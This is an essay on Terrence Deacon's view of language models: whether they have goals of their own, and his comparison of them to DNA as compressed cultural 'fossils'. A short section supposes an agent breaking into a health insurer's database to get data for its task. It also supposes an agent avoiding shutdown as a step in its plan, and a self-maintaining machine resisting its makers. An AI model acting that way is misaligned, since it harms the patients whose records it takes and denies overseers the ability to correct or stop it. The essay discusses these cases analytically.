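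In a comment on Segall's account of the debate, Levin wrote that "it's all about the observer", and that it takes hard work to notice agency in something as simple as a sorting algorithm. His sense of "goal" is useful for predicting what an agent will do. For example, treating a thermostat as aiming at 20 degrees helps predict its behavior on a cold night. But a thermostat with a faulty sensor is in error only by the standard of the person who set it. Deacon's sense of "goal" matters to someone asking whether anything could be good or bad for the agent itself.

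### Does the material matter?

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system's states affect one another and its behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Deacon largely agrees that the material doesn't matter, and he and García-Valdecasas write that a great many physical processes could be organised like an autogen. But he counts the physical work as part of that organisation, so a simulated autogen does not maintain itself, just as a simulated sun does not attract planets. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* similarly argues that computation is probably not enough for consciousness, and that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more life-like.

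But running software is physical too. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, uses electricity to rewrite memory chips, and it dies out if people delete the copies faster than it makes them. It doesn't build the computers it runs on, but a polio virus doesn't build the cells that copy it either, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that parasitic viruses can benefit or come to harm. Deacon could reply that a virus has a shell that assembles itself, but that seems too small a difference to decide which things have ends of their own. If a virus can have them while relying on a cell's machinery, he may have to accept that some software has them too. The case would then be stronger for a language model that spread as worms do than for the agent that books flights.

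### Harm without wants

A machine without goals of its own can still do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Suppose a company tells an agent to compile statistics on the cost of surgery, and the agent breaks into a health insurer's database and copies patient records because the figures there are more complete. This harms the patients even if nothing matters to the agent.

A machine without intrinsic goals could also still protect itself. An agent can't finish a job if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown can become a step in its plan. Deacon described a different danger on Hunger for Wholeness, that people may become as absorbed in AI as Narcissus was in his reflection and mistake it for another living being.

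Deacon's theory suggests that a machine that met all three conditions would be especially hard to control. An operator can in principle give today's agents a new goal and leave the rest of the system intact. The goal of this machine would be to stay in existence, and engineers couldn't remove that goal without destroying the machine. Building one would be the best test of Deacon's view, but it would also create a new reason for a machine to resist its makers.

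## If language models are not minds, what does Deacon think they are?

In June 2025 Deacon compared language models to DNA in a paper with Parham Pourdavood, a computational cognitive scientist, and Michael Jacob, who works in psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco. *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon, 2025) argues that a model stores compressed patterns left by people's speech and writing, and that these patterns mean something only when people interpret them afresh. The paper calls the patterns "fossils", which keep relations between words but have lost the life those words came from. It rejects two common descriptions of language models, as "autonomous intelligence" and as "mere programmed mimicry".

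Deacon thinks DNA came to record an organisation that already existed, and that it means nothing without that organisation. Comparing language models to DNA therefore doesn't put them in charge of culture, though it might seem to, because biologists often describe DNA as the program that runs the cell.

### How a molecule could become a record

In *How Molecules Became Signs*, Deacon (2021) starts from the autogen, his imaginary self-repairing system of catalysts in a shell, and asks how it could acquire something like a gene. He argues against the idea that life's information began with a molecule such as RNA copying itself, because a copy is only another object with the same structure, and making more copies doesn't make any of them about anything.

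An autogen would need one to become more complex. Two kinds of catalyst can pair in only one way, but 20 kinds can pair in 190 ways, and most of those reactions would waste material, so something has to suppress them.

Deacon's candidate is a chain of nucleotides, the units of RNA and DNA. Following the physicist Freeman Dyson, he supposes that nucleotides first carried energy, as some still do in cells. Loose, energy-rich nucleotides could damage a dormant autogen, but they are harmless when linked in a chain. Their order would be random at first, but each stretch of the chain would have a slightly different shape, so different catalysts would stick to different stretches. Catalysts close together would react more often than those further apart. Autogens whose chains brought useful combinations of catalysts together would repair and reproduce themselves better, so natural selection would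 favour those sequences.

The catalysts could then lose their chemical affinity for the right partners, since their positions on the chain now determined which ones interacted. Deacon calls this offloading. The chain has become a record of how the system works and guides its rebuilding. It lasts because the reactions don't use it up. Outside the autogen, it is just a molecule with a certain shape. Deacon calls DNA and RNA "semiotic artifacts", and *LLMs as Humanity's DNA* (Pourdavood, 2025) applies the same term to language models.

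Deacon admits that this scenario is speculative and falls well short of explaining the genetic code. It drew sixteen commentaries, only a few of which he could answer in his reply. But the comparison with language models doesn't depend on the chemistry. We know that culture came before language models, because people had been writing for thousands of years before anyone trained a program on their texts.

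### Four shared features

Pourdavood and colleagues compare DNA and language models under the headings of compression, decompression, externalization and recursion. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, can serve as the example for DNA. For language models, suppose Maria asks a chatbot to help her write to the widow of Tom, who taught Maria to sail.

Compression means storing less than the whole. The gene for one of haemoglobin's chains specifies the order of the chain's 146 amino acids but not its folded shape, which results from chemistry after a cell builds the chain. A language model is likewise far smaller than its training text. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 60 terabytes, while 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 0.2 terabytes, 300 times less. A model that size can't store every condolence letter, so it mostly stores what many of them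 share, such as an expression of sorrow, a memory of the dead person and an offer of help.

In decompression, something uses the stored pattern to produce a full result. A cell copies the gene into RNA and builds the chain from it, and the chain folds and joins three others. With a language model, Maria's request supplies the details about Tom and the sailing. The program combines them with the general pattern of a condolence letter and writes a letter that nobody has written before. Pourdavood (2024), in *AI reframed as an organic evolutionary process fueled by human creativity*, gives people a part in this step too, because what the patterns can lead to depends on people interpreting and using them creatively.

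Externalization stores the pattern where the activity itself won't wear it away. DNA is largely inert, so it outlasts the reactions it helps to organise. A model's weights are a file that outlasts the people whose letters shaped it. Writing already did this for culture. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes writing as a store of past decisions that spares later generations from working everything out again, and AI as its latest extension. Maria could find other people's letters in a library, but the model drafts a new one for her.

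Recursion feeds the results back into the process. Some proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, including genes for other proteins that do the same. Maria's letter may influence how her friends write theirs, and if enough such letters end up online, developers may train the next model on them.

Deacon's recent work on evolution suggests why he and his colleagues recommend models for "playful hypothesis-generation in a low-stakes, simulated environment". He told Hunger for Wholeness in September 2025 that haemoglobin diversified because its gene was accidentally duplicated, which allowed the copies to vary. One resulting form binds oxygen more tightly, so a fetus can take it from its mother's blood. In his next book, *Falling Up*, he argues that complexity arises "not by work but by play". A chatbot gives people similar freedom to experiment. Maria can throw away five drafts without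 hurting anybody, and a biologist can ask for twenty explanations of a strange result and test the two that look promising.

### How good is the analogy?

Maria knows what a condolence letter is for, whereas a cell builds haemoglobin without understanding what blood is for. If the draft praises Tom's patience and she remembers him swearing at every knot, she can cut the sentence. Deacon can accommodate this difference because he thinks cells and people interpret at different levels. But the difference limits what the analogy can prove. Cells show that a record can be useful without containing any understanding, even if whatever reads it doesn't understand it either. DNA therefore gives us no reason to think that a model's output needs a human reader to be useful.

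DNA and language also differ in how much work the reader has to do. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) points out that the genetic code is almost independent of context, whereas human language depends heavily on it. The nucleotides GAG specify the same amino acid in nearly every gene, but "sorry" expresses sympathy in Maria's letter and an apology in a letter about a broken window. A language model handles much of this context itself. Its file of weights may resemble DNA, but the running program also does some of the reading that the cell does in biology.

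Calling the patterns "compressed" doesn't settle whether a model understands them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) responds to the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a model to a "blurry JPEG" of the web by arguing that compression may be how models form representations. For instance, the most compact way to store a million correct sums is to store a method of addition. Pourdavood and colleagues write that models preserve regularities of culture "without containing understanding of embodied human experience". That may be true, but compression alone doesn't support the claim, so they need Deacon's argument about stakes.

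Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, reaches a similar view without drawing on biology. He describes generative AI as "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". In his view, models write by formula, but so do people much of the time, and that is fine. This explains Maria's letter at least as well as the DNA analogy. The analogy adds the evolutionary claim that stored patterns help a culture vary and produce something new.

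Nearly half of human DNA derives from transposable elements, sequences that can spread through a genome whether or not they help the organism. *Cognition spaces* (2026) compares them to ideas that spread through a culture, and warns that AI could give more influence to ideas that serve something other than human well-being. The comparison with DNA supports this warning as well as Pourdavood's hope for a "harmonious" relationship between people and AI.

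### When nobody reads the output

Pourdavood and colleagues write that the compressed patterns "only become meaningful through human reinterpretation". This describes Maria and her chatbot well, but it describes agents that act through other software less well. Suppose a shop's agent detects that the bread is late and messages the bakery's agent, which reroutes the van. Nobody reads either message, but the bread arrives at seven instead of nine.

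Deacon could reply that the messages still get their meaning from human purposes, because people wanted the bread and will eat it. That position is reasonable but weaker than the paper's. People now take part at the beginning and end of a long process, and they don't reinterpret most of the text in between.

Training has also changed. Developers train models partly on text that other models wrote, which is at best a fossil of a fossil. They also reward answers that a computer can check, so a model can learn a method because it works, even if no person ever wrote it down. "Fossils" of human expression poorly describes what such training leaves in the weights, but the comparison with DNA fits better than before, because in Deacon's scenario a sequence also survives because it works.

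*TerraLingua* (2026) removes the human reader more deliberately. In its simulated world, language model agents leave artifacts that outlast them, and later agents can build on these without any outside standard of quality. A tradition could accumulate without any person interpreting it. Deacon could say that such a tradition means nothing to the agents, for the same reason that he thinks ChatGPT understands nothing. But he would then be using human reinterpretation as a condition for calling the patterns meaningful, and it would no longer describe how the patterns are used.

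### Mirrors, shovels and writing

Deacon warns about Narcissus but still thinks the mirror is useful. He told Hunger for Wholeness that a reflection "has no depth, has no life, but it's a useful tool", and that people use mirrors to take care of their bodies without confusing the reflection with the body. The paper similarly recommends language models as a tool for self-reflection, though a language model reflects many people at once. Maria sees in her draft what thousands of strangers tend to write about the dead, which may help her notice what was different about Tom.

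He also compared computers to a shovel, which is useful because it is stiff and hands aren't. He counts the abacus, the calculator and writing as prostheses of this kind. By this reasoning, a computer is useful because it works differently from a brain.

Writing is Deacon's main example of what people lose by relying on such tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will make people stupid, because they will stop training their memories. Deacon thinks Socrates was right about the loss. Some people then could recite the whole *Iliad*, and they probably knew more than modern readers about finding food and shelter. But because people wrote things down, Deacon can know what Socrates and Newton thought. He sees the same trade-off in mobile phones, which have left many people unable to remember their family's numbers, and in the James Webb Space Telescope, which he guesses drew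 on the work of millions of minds. In his view, people give up some autonomy and depend more on one another, but they can do things that none of them could do alone.

This is another case of offloading, like the catalysts that lost their preferences once the chain had taken over. Writing mainly took over memory, and readers still had to judge what they read. A chatbot can also take over the judging, if Maria asks it which draft is best and sends that one. By Deacon's logic, an ability that people stop needing tends to decay. That is a problem for the 2025 paper, which relies on human interpretation to keep a model's output connected to human life.

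### The noosphere and the queen bees

Deacon places this bargain in a larger story about the noosphere, a shared sphere of human thought. The idea comes from the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who sometimes called it a "brain of brains", according to Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*. In his 2023 talk *On Being a Noospheric Species*, Deacon says that humans have long belonged to a noosphere, because language lets them share thoughts and think together.

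The organisation Human Energy exists to promote this idea. It partly funded Deacon's 2021 paper, Pourdavood leads its AI research, and Jacob has listed it as an affiliation. Deacon's two co-authors make bolder claims than he does. *Evolutionary principles shape the health of humanity as a planetary-scale organism* (Jacob and Pourdavood, 2025) treats humanity as a single living thing, and Pourdavood has suggested that creative use of language models could help "identity and agency" develop on a planetary scale.

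Deacon told Hunger for Wholeness that evolution has often merged individuals into larger wholes, and that not all the results are attractive. The cells of a human body have little autonomy, and some die on schedule as an embryo develops. Worker bees give up reproducing and die to defend the hive. He would prefer something like the roughly twenty other kinds of multicellular life whose members can live alone part of the time. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, feed separately in the soil and gather into one body when food runs out. Even so, about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that holds up the rest.

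He fears a future of "queen bees", meaning totalitarian rulers, big corporations, and people with money and influence. He thinks that to avoid it, most of the world must first have more than it needs to survive, because people struggling for food can't risk experimenting or cooperating widely. The DNA analogy leaves out much of this concern, because nearly every cell in a body carries its own copy of the genome, whereas a few companies control the weights of the strongest language models.

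Deacon's practical advice is to keep computing and thinking distinct so that people can combine them well. For Maria, that might mean letting the chatbot suggest an outline and deciding for herself what to say about Tom. Deacon offers very little on regulation or technical safety. He didn't tell Hunger for Wholeness how governments should restrain his queen bees, and the topics The Trajectory lists for its 2026 interview include neither subject. The omission matters more now that language models can act. He and his colleagues recommend using them in low-stakes settings, where a bad draft does no harm, but giving an agent access to a bank account is not low-stakes.
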